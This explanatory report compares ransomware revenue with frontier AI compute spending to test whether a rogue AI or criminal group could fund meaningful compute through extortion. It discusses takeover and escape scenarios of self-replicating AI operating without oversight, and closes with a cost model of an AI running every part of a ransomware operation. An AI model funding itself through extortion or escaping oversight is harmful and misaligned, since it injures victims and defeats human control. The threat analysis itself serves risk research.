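# Ransomware income compared with the cost of frontier AI compute

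## The comparison and the argument built on it

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock an organization's files and demand money to unlock them. The criminal trade built on these attacks, also called ransomware, operates almost entirely online, collects its money in cryptocurrency and took in about $820 million in 2025. Frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time, comes from a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frontier labs train and run their models on specialized chips, and the biggest spenders among them now put tens of billions of dollars a year into compute, the processing capacity those chips provide.

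The comparison matters to people who worry about AI systems, or criminals equipped with them, gathering resources illegally. In some accounts of an AI escaping human control, the AI funds itself through crime. Ransomware is a common example because online extortion requires no registered company or legal name. *Root Cause*, a discussion of how self-replicating AI might earn money, argues that lawful online work would probably bring in too little to train new models, whereas ransomware could in theory fund the training. The opposing view is that an actor living on ransomware money could buy so little compute compared with the frontier labs that it would remain a niche player.

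### How an attack becomes money

An attack starts with access to a victim's network, and most victims are targets of opportunity. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes a market in which initial access brokers gain access to many networks, pick out the promising businesses and sell that access, typically for thousands of dollars.

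Whoever holds the access then encrypts the victim's files, steals copies of them, or does both. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cyber-defense agency, calls the combination double extortion, in which the victim pays both to recover the files and to keep them from being published. Some attackers skip the encryption and rely on the threat to publish. *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a review of online crime by Europol, the EU police agency, reports that attackers have shifted towards that threat because modern companies cope better with losing data than with having it leaked.

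The criminals then demand a ransom and often negotiate. Only a small share of victims pay, nearly always in Bitcoin. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a US Treasury study of reports from financial institutions, found Bitcoin in 97% of the payments it covered. Bitcoin transfers are recorded on a public ledger, so analysts who can tie a wallet to a criminal group can add up what the wallet received. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis compiled the $820 million figure by totaling such payments. The criminals still have to convert the cryptocurrency into spendable money, and specialists sell that service too.

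The most common arrangement is ransomware as a service. Operators supply the software and the brand, and run a leak site, where they name victims and threaten to publish their data. Affiliates carry out the attacks and give the operators a share of each ransom. The operators' share was about 45% until shortly before the British paper appeared, and NCSC and NCA say competition among operators had begun to push it down. Qilin, a dominant group in 2025, let its affiliates keep 80–85%, according to Europol. Other groups keep the work in house. The now defunct Conti paid most of its attackers a salary plus commission, and its core group kept the rest.

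### What compute is for

Developers buy compute as chips or rent it by the hour. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

AI needs compute for experiments, training and inference. Researchers first run experiments, many of them small trials of an idea before anyone spends a large sum on it. They then train the model through a long computation that adjusts its internal numbers using vast amounts of data. This produces a set of files, which is the finished model. Inference is the use of that model afterwards. Every answer and every step an AI agent takes uses some compute, and ten copies working at once use roughly ten times as much as one.

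The final training run accounts for a small part of an AI developer's compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for training, including experiments, and $2.7 billion for inference.

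Epoch AI observes that if most of the money goes on experiments to find out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. An actor willing to use an open-weight model, meaning one whose files are public, avoids even that expense and pays only for inference, because somebody else has already paid for the experiments and the training run.

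### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Ransom totals measure gross income, which is everything victims sent. Retained income is what a group has left after paying partners, staff and launderers and losing money to police seizures. Access brokers received about $14 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, a news report on Chainalysis's figures. That is less than 2% of the ransoms, so the split between operator and affiliate matters far more. The retained income can also end up with one person. The National Crime Agency found about $95 million in a wallet associated with Conti's leader when the leader left the group in early 2022, while the remaining members could no longer pay wages and temporarily disbanded.

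The relevant figure for a lab is its spending, because a lab can spend more than it earns. Epoch AI cites projections that put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Investors will fund such a shortfall for a company with prospects, but a criminal group has no comparable source of funding. Comparing criminal income with a lab's income would therefore make the two look closer than they are.

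Income is also a yearly flow, whereas a data center is mostly a one-off purchase. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Measured against the running cost, the world's ransomware gangs could between them almost keep such a site going. Measured against the capital cost, a whole year of ransoms would buy about 2% of it. Both calculations are correct and they answer different questions. To put the costs on one footing, divide the purchase price P by the equipment's life in years L, and add the yearly running cost R:

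yearly cost = P / L + R

With a life of ten years, which is generous for AI chips, that gives 38 / 10 + 0.9, or $4.7 billion a year.

Renting removes the up-front payment, because the owner includes the cost of the hardware and power, plus a profit, in the hourly rate. Large companies rent too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024, and that by 2026 SpaceX was renting out capacity to Anthropic and Google. An actor with a modest and irregular income can therefore rent as many chips, for as many hours, as it can afford, without having to pay for a building. But it then depends on a provider that can ask who the customer is and can switch the machines off. An owner avoids both problems but has to house and power the hardware somewhere.

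Damage figures cause the most confusion because they are far larger than ransoms and little of the money reaches criminals. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, according to The Record, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that the casino company MGM paid no ransom but still estimated its damage at over $100 million. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites a projection that ransomware "costs" could top $265 billion a year by 2031, more than 300 times what the gangs took in 2025.

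*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, estimates that all cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About $100 billion of that is defense spending, and another $200 billion is businesses' direct losses and response costs. The remaining $200 billion is money stolen or extorted from individuals. That last part is close to criminal income, but ransomware can account for very little of it.

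*Root Cause* bases its argument on an average ransom of about $5 million in 2024. The mean in FinCEN's data for that year was roughly $500,000 per incident ($734 million across 1,476 incidents), a tenth of the figure in *Root Cause*. FinCEN's median payment was $155,257, and Chainalysis's was $12,738.

### Rogue actors and three senses of growth

In this comparison, a rogue actor is either a criminal group using AI or an AI system acting outside anyone's control, and in both cases it must fund itself illegally. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario in which such systems spread from mid-2026, defines "rogue AIs" as self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. A human gang and an AI system would probably spend differently. The gang's members want houses and cars, and compute is one of several business expenses. The AI system needs compute to operate and has no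 living expenses, so it could spend nearly all its retained income on chips.

The definition excludes governments and any company that can raise money lawfully. The comparison concerns what money can buy, so it also excludes compute that an intruder hijacks.

"Meaningful compute growth" for such an actor can mean three things:

- (a) Enough to keep running and making copies. This takes inference only. The bar is an absolute sum, the price of keeping a given number of copies going.
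- (b) Enough to adapt or train models behind the frontier. Adapting means giving an existing open-weight model some further training, which costs far less than building one from nothing. Training an older class of model from scratch costs more, but the bar is again an absolute sum, and it falls as chips and methods improve.
- (c) Enough to keep pace with a frontier lab. Here the bar moves upward. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

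### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for the niche player runs as follows.

1. The actor earns about what ransomware earns now.
2. Frontier compute costs far more than that.
3. Criminal money buys compute at the market price or worse.
4. The income cannot grow fast enough to close the gap.
5. What counts is compute relative to the frontier.

Conclusion: the actor stays a niche player.

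The first four premises together make a claim about a ratio. Let B be the actor's yearly compute budget and F a frontier lab's, and let p and q be the prices that the actor and the lab pay for a unit of compute. The actor's compute as a fraction of the lab's is then

(B / p) ÷ (F / q) = (B / F) × (q / p)

Premise 1 gives the size of B, and premise 2 is that F is much larger. Premise 3 is that q / p is at most 1, so the actor gets no discount to make up for its small budget. Premise 4 concerns how the fraction changes over time. If the ratio of the two prices stays constant, the fraction is multiplied each year by the growth factor of B divided by that of F. With F growing fourfold each year, the fraction would halve every year even for an actor that doubled its budget annually.

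To rule out growth in sense (c), the argument needs premises 1, 2 and 4 to hold in full. Premise 3 can be somewhat weaker. If a lab outspends the actor fifty to one and a supplier sells to the actor at half price, the lab still gets twenty-five times as much compute. This step does not use premise 5, because keeping pace is by definition a relative standard. The argument needs premise 5 afterwards, to conclude that an actor who "cannot keep pace" is a "niche player".

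Sense (b) requires a different set of premises. The price of frontier compute does not determine whether someone can afford to adapt an open-weight model, so premise 2 is not needed. The argument instead needs a premise about the cost of adapting or training a lesser model, which it lacks. Premise 1 is still needed, as is premise 4, restated as the claim that income will remain below that cost. Premise 3 matters more here than it did for sense (c), because paying double could determine whether a particular training run is affordable.

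For sense (a), the argument has the same structure, but the actor needs less money. Premises 1, 3 and 4 now have to show that the actor cannot pay an hourly bill for inference, and that bill does not depend on what Anthropic or OpenAI spends.

So the argument depends heavily on premise 5, which allows someone to grant the actor (a) and (b) and still call it a niche player. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the other four and still hold that a modest number of AI systems, running without oversight and covering their own costs, is a serious problem.

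Premise 1 also needs to be kept separate from premise 4, because it describes a starting income rather than a limit on growth. The objection that AI could attack many more victims at once, or extort them more skillfully, applies to premise 4. If an actor lived on fraud instead of ransomware, that would challenge premise 1, because GovAI's figure for individuals' losses is much larger.

### Three test budgets

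Worked examples need fixed sums, and three yearly budgets cover the range from one criminal business to all of them.

The smallest amount, $20 million, represents an operator's share. A ransomware-as-a-service group would have this much, before its own costs, if its affiliates collected $100 million in ransoms and it kept 20%, the highest share Qilin's operators keep under its terms.

A $200 million budget represents a top ransomware group's gross income in its best year. FinCEN linked about $395.3 million in 2022–2024 to ALPHV/BlackCat, the highest total for any group, and $252.4 million to LockBit. ALPHV/BlackCat's total averages $132 million a year over the three years. But US law enforcement disrupted the group in December 2023, so most of the money probably arrived in the first two years, at a rate near $200 million a year. An actor could keep that much only if it did all the work itself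 instead of paying affiliates.

The largest budget, $820 million, is Chainalysis's estimate of all ransomware income in 2025. Chainalysis expects to revise the estimate to about $900 million as it links more wallets to criminals. No group in FinCEN's data received as much as half of $820 million over three years. Treating $820 million as one actor's budget assumes an extreme case, in which one gang or AI system has taken over the business of all the others and spends all the income on compute.

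## What the whole ransomware economy earns in a year

Chainalysis's totals begin at $220 million for 2019 and have ranged from about $570 million to $1.25 billion a year since then. According to CPO Magazine, payments roughly quadrupled to $905 million in 2020, when the pandemic pushed companies into remote work and cloud services, and reached $983 million in 2021. They fell to $567 million in 2022, and Chainalysis attributes part of that drop to the war in Ukraine. ASIS International reports that the war disrupted some gangs and turned others towards espionage and destruction. Payments peaked in 2023, which Chainalysis first estimated at $1.1 billion and later raised to $1.25 billion in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). The totals for the next two years were well below that.

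| Year | First estimate | Later estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | $220 million | |
| 2020 | | $905 million | |
| 2021 | | $983 million | |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | +24% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | about +14% |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | +10% |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $900 million expected | +10% |

The figures for 2019 to 2021 are those Chainalysis gave in early 2024.

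### From wallets to a yearly total

Chainalysis's estimates for earlier years keep rising after publication because it adds the past payments to each cryptocurrency address it newly links to a ransomware group. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that these additions raised the 2022 total by $110 million.

The time lag distorts comparisons between years. Chainalysis reports an 8% fall from 2024 to 2025, but that compares a first estimate for 2025 with a 2024 figure that had a year to grow. The first estimates for the two years are almost equal, and if the 2025 total reaches $900 million, it will slightly exceed the 2024 total. A single ransom can also be as large as the change between years. In 2024 one victim paid $75 million to a group called Dark Angels, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, and the reported fall was $72 million. The data support little more than the conclusion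 that ransomware income has been flat since 2024.

The totals are lower bounds mainly because nobody has found all the wallets. Chainalysis also leaves out Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide transfers, though this makes little difference for ransomware, since FinCEN's data include about $26 million in Monero payments and roughly $2 billion in Bitcoin payments. But for certain types of crime, Chainalysis now includes addresses it suspects are criminal based on blockchain patterns, with confidence ranging from likely to almost certain. If ransomware is one of those types, the total may include money that wasn't ransom.

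The totals count only ransom payments. Ransomware operators can now profit by selling subscriptions to their software, according to Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace, cited in The Record. Other criminals pay for those subscriptions, so the sales don't add to the ransomware economy's total income. Gangs can also resell stolen data, and the totals exclude that income.

### What US financial institutions report

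FinCEN instead uses the reports of suspicious transactions that US financial institutions file under the Bank Secrecy Act. It searched them for variations of the word "ransomware", checked them for duplicates and false positives, and dated each incident by when it first occurred. The totals were about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The 2023 total was 77% higher than the 2022 total, which implies about $620 million for 2022.

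These sums are less exact than they look. The three years add up to roughly $2.4 billion, but FinCEN's headline total for the same period is "more than $2.1 billion". For 2013 to 2021, the document gives about $2.4 billion in its summary and $1.56 billion in its section on method. FinCEN also calls 2023 the highest year ever, yet Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022) gives nearly $1.2 billion for 2021. That older count used institutions' filing dates, so it could include attacks from earlier years, and the two series cannot be combined into one.

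FinCEN hears only from institutions that fall under US rules, so its totals ought to be far smaller than a worldwide count. They are almost the same size:

| Year | Chainalysis, worldwide | FinCEN, US reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $567 million | about $620 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |

FinCEN's total is probably too high. Its reports can cover attempted payments and transfers between accounts as well as completed payments, and 176 of the 7,395 reports concern victims who paid nothing. Chainalysis probably misses some payments, because a financial company that helps a client buy Bitcoin for a ransom may know what the money is for even if no analyst ever ties the receiving wallet to a gang.

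The two also count different payments. FinCEN's median payment was $124,097 in 2022 and $175,000 in 2023, and in 2024 it was still more than ten times Chainalysis's median. A small business's $1,000 Bitcoin payment appears on the blockchain but is unlikely to prompt a bank to file a report.

### The 28% payment rate

Ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims on their leak sites in 2025 than in 2024, according to the tracking service eCrime.ch, but their income did not rise to match. Chainalysis found that only 28% of victims paid. Its *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) says the share of ransoms paid "potentially reached an all-time low", though news reports widely called it the lowest on record. The report attributes the low share to better incident response, closer attention from regulators and police action against the gangs.

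The payment rate appears to have fallen sharply. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* lists Chainalysis's figures as 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024, which fits better with the rounded 63% in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

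Chainalysis gives no formula for the rate, and the older values are hard to reconcile with other evidence. In its report a year earlier, Chainalysis said that fewer than half of the recorded incidents in 2024 led to a payment, which contradicts the 63% figure if both figures measure the same thing. Firms that help victims respond to attacks also see much lower rates. Kivu Consulting told Chainalysis that about 30% of its negotiations ended in payment. Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* reports that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to the response firm Coveware.

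There is a likely explanation. Chainalysis links the record low directly to the surge in leak-site claims, and the caption of its chart in The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* calls the figures "conversion rates". So the company may divide the number of payments it sees on the blockchain by the number of victims on leak sites. Gangs mostly use those sites to name victims who have not paid, so the payers would largely be missing from the denominator. The result would be a ratio of payers to refusers, which is higher than the share of all victims who pay. If R is that ratio, the share is

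share who pay = R / (1 + R)

An R of 0.288 gives a share of 22% for 2025, close to Coveware's rate, and an R of 0.628 gives 39% for 2024, which agrees with "fewer than half". This reconstruction is a guess, but it makes the published figures consistent with one another.

If it is right, it also shows how many fewer victims paid. Half as many claims again, at a rate that fell from 62.8% to 28.8%, means that the number of payments dropped by about 31%:

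(1.5 × 0.288) / 0.628 = 0.69

Some of that drop will probably disappear. Analysts count leak-site claims at once but count payments only after identifying the wallets, so the latest year's rate always starts too low. A late upward revision of 10% in the total paid, as in 2024, would raise the rate from 28.8% to about 32% if the number of payments rose by the same proportion.

Leak sites are a poor measure of attacks. After police disrupted the LockBit group in 2024, up to 68% of the victims it posted were repeated or made up, according to Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future. More than 100 organizations appeared on two or more sites that year. Counting fake claims as attacks makes the payment rate look lower than it is.

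One response firm, S-RM, saw payment rates rise instead of fall. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that 24% of the victims S-RM worked with paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024, and that the average ransom was $296,000. Each firm sees only its own clients, so the ten-point rise may reflect who hired S-RM more than how victims in general behaved. For 2025, though, Coveware's rate, S-RM's rate and the share reconstructed from Chainalysis's ratio all fall between about 22% and 24%.

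### Why the median rose while the total fell

The median payment on the blockchain rose 368%, from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. A median can jump just because small payments disappear. Suppose five victims pay ransoms of $1,000, $1,000, $12,000, $60,000 and $700,000. The median is $12,000 and the total is $774,000. If the two victims who paid $1,000 stop paying and the largest payment drops to $640,000, the median rises to $60,000, even though no victim pays more than before and the total falls by 8%.

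Actual payments in 2024 fell into three clusters, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. Some groups, such as Phobos, averaged less than $1,000 per payment, others around $10,000, and a third set more than $100,000. With payments clustered this way, losing part of the lowest cluster can move the median up to the next one. A 31% fall in the number of payments would be enough if most of the missing ones were small.

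Jackie Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told The Defiant that the price of Bitcoin probably didn't cause the rise in the median payment, because gangs set their demands in dollars or other ordinary currencies. Koven thought "high outlier payments" were a likelier cause, but a few huge ransoms would raise the average and hardly move the median. The Record attributes the rise to gangs going after larger victims, whereas Corsin Camichel, the founder of eCrime.ch, sees them turning to small and medium-sized companies. Without the number of payments in each size range, nobody outside Chainalysis can tell which explanation is right. Either way, the rise is weak evidence about total income, because most of the money comes from payments far above the median.

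### The evidence for 2026

Ransomware attackers claimed more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter. The security company Check Point counted 2,830 on leak sites (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Other counts for the quarter were 2,627 claimed attacks, from the research site Comparitech (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and almost 3,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*). *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly's (2026) review for the security company Emsisoft, also describes new highs.

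The first half of the year was quieter. The security company Bitdefender counted 4,641 claims from January to June, 6% more than a year earlier, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Some of the summer's record consists of old cases. Pogorelec notes that a group called DeadLock posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, apparently from older attacks it had never listed. The claims also come from more groups. Check Point counted 117 active names in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second.

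In the same quarter, the median and average payments among Coveware's cases again moved in opposite directions. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a median of $400,000, up 167% from the second quarter, and an average of $1,025,278, down 45%. Those changes imply a second-quarter median of about $150,000 and an average of about $1.9 million. Coveware thinks the market has split, with criminals pressing mid-sized companies for more while large ones refuse to pay millions over stolen data alone. A few very large ransoms in the second quarter would also produce a similar drop in the average.

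Payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter but stayed near their historic lows. When attackers had only stolen data, nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment. Victims also have a new reason to refuse, because leaked internal chats from an extortion gang called the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

None of this gives a total for 2026. More attacks at roughly the same payment rate would mean somewhat higher income than in 2025, if the extra victims are real and as wealthy as the earlier ones. There is no sign in the available figures that income has grown several-fold.

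### A plausible upper bound

FinCEN's data include ransom payments whether or not anyone has traced the wallet, so they offer one way to estimate how much the gangs could have earned in 2025 if Chainalysis misses much of their income.

1. US organizations made up 47% of the victims on leak sites in 2023, in figures that ASIS International takes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Dividing FinCEN's totals by 0.47 scales them up to the world, and gives $2.3 billion for 2023 and $1.6 billion for 2024.
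2. Those sums are 1.9 and 1.75 times Chainalysis's totals for the same years.
3. Applying the higher ratio to the $900 million that Chainalysis expects for 2025 gives $1.7 billion.
4. Some US payments never reach FinCEN. If it misses a third of them, the total rises to $2.5 billion.

The first step assumes that US victims' share of ransom payments equals their share of leak-site posts. Their share of payments is probably larger, since Chainalysis finds that gangs regard US organizations as especially valuable targets. If so, scaling by victim count overstates what the rest of the world pays. The calculation also treats every dollar in FinCEN's data as a paid ransom. Both assumptions raise the result, which is appropriate for an upper bound. The missing third in the last step is a guess not based on data.

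A second estimate starts from the number of victims. Bitdefender counted 4,381 claimed victims in the first half of 2025, or about 8,760 a year at that pace. Suppose leak sites list every victim who refused to pay and no one who paid. If 24% of all victims paid, as among S-RM's clients, there were 24 payers for every 76 refusers, or about 2,770 payers a year. At S-RM's average ransom of $296,000, they would have paid $820 million. This matches Chainalysis's estimate exactly, though partly by luck, because the inputs are so rough. At Coveware's average for the third quarter of 2026, the same number of payers would have paid $2.8 billion. That is probably too high, because victims who hire a specialist negotiator tend to face larger demands than other victims.

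The two routes give a ceiling of about $3 billion for 2025, rounded up, which is between three and four times Chainalysis's first estimate. For 2023, the record year, the four steps give $3.5 billion. The real income is probably much closer to Chainalysis's figure, because reaching the ceiling requires several unfavorable assumptions to hold at once. But a comparison of criminal income with a lab's budget should still allow for income as high as the ceiling.

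### Income and damage

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), making it the costliest cyber incident in British history. That loss is close to the upper bound for all ransoms paid worldwide that year.

Damage and income can also move in different directions. A victim that refuses to pay may face a longer shutdown and a larger bill, while the attacker earns nothing. Chainalysis judged that ransoms stayed flat in 2025 while the harm grew. The retailer Marks & Spencer suffered long outages and lost hundreds of millions of pounds in market value, and an attack on the dialysis provider DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients.

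## What the largest groups earn and what they keep

The highest published totals for any ransomware group are around $500 million, covering four or five years. The top earners averaged roughly $90 million to $200 million a year while active. Most of them shared the money with affiliates, so the people running the groups kept far less.

### Income by group

FinCEN's breakdown is the most detailed official source, although it covers only payments that US institutions reported for 2022 to 2024. FinCEN identified 267 ransomware variants, which correspond roughly to groups. The top ten received about $1.5 billion, about 70% of the $2.1 billion total. FinCEN also lists monthly amounts for these ten, ranging from $1.9 million to $10.9 million. Those amounts match each group's three-year total divided by 36, so they are averages that include months when some groups no longer existed.

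ALPHV/BlackCat was still able to attack the health company Change Healthcare in February 2024, two months after police disrupted the group, according to *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a summary from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). If the group's $395.3 million arrived over 24 to 26 months, it took in $180–200 million a year. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FinCEN ransomware payments peaked in 2023* dates the police action against Hive to January 2023. Hive's $96.3 million in FinCEN's data therefore came in over about 13 months, a rate of about $90 million a year.

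The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware* alleges that LockBit extracted at least $500 million between September 2019 and May 2024, or about $107 million a year. Prosecutors count 1,800 US victims among more than 2,500 worldwide. The total is compatible with FinCEN's $252.4 million for LockBit. If the US share of payments matched the US share of victims, FinCEN's figure would scale up to about $350 million worldwide, leaving $150 million or more for the years before 2022.

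The US government's first advisory on Akira, republished in AHA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), put the group's ransomware income at about $42 million as of January 1, 2024, ten months after it appeared. The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2024), updated in November 2025, gives a total of $244.17 million as of late September 2025. Akira therefore took in about $202 million over those 21 months, or about $115 million a year, more than double its 2023 rate.

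Conti's income is harder to measure because FinCEN's figures start in January 2022, shortly before the group broke up. If the $95 million in its leader's wallet came from ransoms, Conti earned at least that much over its lifetime.

| Group | Total | Period of income | Coverage | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | $395.3 million | January 2022 to early 2024 | US reports | $180–200 million |
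| LockBit | $252.4 million | January 2022 to early 2024 | US reports | about $116 million |
| LockBit | at least $500 million | September 2019 to May 2024 | worldwide | about $107 million |
| Black Basta | $137.7 million | 2022 to 2024 | US reports | about $46 million |
| Akira | $120.9 million | March 2023 to December 2024 | US reports | about $66 million |
| Akira | $244.2 million | March 2023 to September 2025 | worldwide | about $95 million |
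| Hive | $96.3 million | January 2022 to January 2023 | US reports | about $89 million |

The number of attacks a group carries out is a poor predictor of its income. FinCEN recorded 353 incidents each for ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, but ALPHV/BlackCat received $143 million more. Phobos, which attacked small businesses, had 202 incidents, and Hive made seven times as much from 77.

The largest known ransom, the $75 million that Dark Angels received in 2024, is slightly more than the $73.2 million that FinCEN records for the group BlackSuit over three years. ODNI lists a Dark Angels attack on a Fortune 50 company in 2024, which is probably the same case. A gang cannot plan on a payment that large, but one would fund a rogue actor for several years at the smallest test budget.

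### Qilin's missing total

Qilin has listed more victims than any other group in recent years, but there is no official estimate of its income. Stoik's *Following one ransom, properly* points out in a case study that Ransomwhere, a public database of ransom payments, has no entries for Qilin.

A group's income can be roughly estimated from the number of victims it names. Qilin named 1,496 victims in the twelve months to July 2026 and Akira 1,205, according to figures from the security company Sophos in Infosecurity Magazine's *Qilin Dominates Ransomware Market Amid Growing Cybercrime Consolidation*. If Qilin's victims paid at the same rate and the same average ransom as S-RM's clients, and again assuming that leak sites list only victims who refused to pay, Qilin would have had about 470 paying victims and an income of about $140 million.

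The same method gives Akira $113 million, close to the $115 million a year in the government's figures. The periods differ and the inputs are crude, so part of the agreement is luck. But the agreement suggests that the method is not wildly wrong, and that Qilin's income is in the same range as that of the earlier leaders.

### Cl0p's mass data thefts

Cl0p instead buys knowledge of an unpublished flaw in widely used business software, steals data from many of the software's users at once and then extorts each of them, usually without encrypting anything. It has done this five times. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid, based on the cases the company handled.

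| Software and date | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, early 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% | about 25 |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100–150 | close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | close to none |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, late 2025 | no estimate | among the lowest of the five | few |

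Cl0p reportedly spent a few hundred thousand dollars on the flaw it used in the Accellion theft, and Coveware thinks the group probably earned tens of millions from it. The MOVEit theft affected at least twenty times as many organizations, but only two or three times as many paid.

Coveware attributes the decline mostly to better-informed victims. Paying neither removes the duty to notify regulators nor prevents lawsuits, and criminals often keep the data anyway. In the MOVEit case, many victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither reason for refusing applied to the Oracle theft, in which the data was often sensitive and victims mostly could not tell what had been taken, but they still did not pay.

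SC Media reports that Cl0p has extorted more than $500 million since 2021. That is hard to reconcile with Coveware's estimates, which imply that 95 to 130 victims paid in the first three thefts. They would have had to pay around $4–5 million each to reach $500 million. Cl0p may have earned a lot from other attacks, or a few companies may have paid much more than the rest. Without evidence of either, the $500 million is better read as a reported lifetime maximum than as a measure of what these campaigns bring in.

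### Where $100 million in ransoms goes

In ransomware as a service, the affiliates' share is by far the largest expense. LockBit's developer typically received 20% of each ransom and the affiliate 80%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The indictment of the developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, alleges that he received at least $100 million. That figure is exactly a fifth of the group's $500 million in ransoms, so prosecutors may have derived one number from the other.

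Qilin's terms are similar, with the 85% rate applying only to ransoms above $3 million, according to the SANS Institute, and Stoik saw an 80/20 split in an April 2026 payment. A newer group, The Gentlemen, reportedly gives affiliates 90%, though BestHub's *Inside The Gentlemen RaaS Leak* is not a strong source. In one negotiation from the group's leaked records, the victim paid $190,000 after an opening demand of $250,000. If the affiliate took 90%, the operators would have kept $19,000.

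Attackers usually buy access to their victims from brokers. The brokers earned at least $14 million in 2025, or about $1.7 million for every $100 million of ransoms. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ in The Record.

Staff costs can be low as well. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) describes leaked chats from The Gentlemen, which showed that a core team of roughly nine people ran one of the world's three largest ransomware operations, partly with AI-assisted tools. At an assumed $200,000 each, their pay would total $1.8 million a year. Conti paid most of its attackers salaries, so it must have spent a larger share of its income on wages.

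The amount of money that groups lose to police seizures is difficult to estimate. Police seized LockBit's websites and servers in February 2024, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not mention any recovered ransom money in its account of the operation. The main financial damage came afterwards, through lost business. As a placeholder, the calculation below subtracts 10% of what is left after costs. Laundering fees would reduce the result further.

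If G is the ransom income, a the affiliates' share, C the running costs and s the share lost to seizures, then

retained income = (G × (1 − a) − C) × (1 − s)

If G is $100 million, a is 80%, C is $3 million ($1.8 million for staff and an assumed $1.2 million for servers and software) and s is 10%, the operator keeps $15.3 million. Doubling staff pay would reduce that by $1.6 million, while moving to a 90/10 split would reduce it by $9 million, to $6.3 million.

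### An AI that does every job

An AI system that carried out the attacks, negotiated with victims and ran the leak site would pay no affiliates or staff, but it would have to pay for inference, and that cost would depend on how many attacks it needed. At S-RM's average ransom and payment rate, collecting $100 million would take about 1,400 victims, of whom about 340 would pay. If inference cost $10,000 per victim, including failed attempts on other targets, the total would be $14.1 million.

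| Item, in millions of dollars | Operator with affiliates | AI doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| Ransoms | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Affiliates | −80.0 | 0 |
| Access brokers | paid by affiliates | −1.7 |
| Staff | −1.8 | 0 |
| Servers and software | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Inference | 0 | −14.1 |
| Seizures (10% of the remainder) | −1.7 | −8.3 |
| **Retained** | **15.3** | **74.7** |

The AI would keep about 75% of the ransoms, compared with about 15% for a human operator, so the AI would have roughly five times as much to spend from the same gross income.

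The share the AI keeps is not very sensitive to the assumed price of inference. If inference cost $1,000 per victim, the AI would retain 86%. Inference would have to cost about $57,000 per victim before the AI kept as little as the operator. The average ransom is $296,000, but only about a quarter of victims pay, so each victim brings in $71,000 on average.

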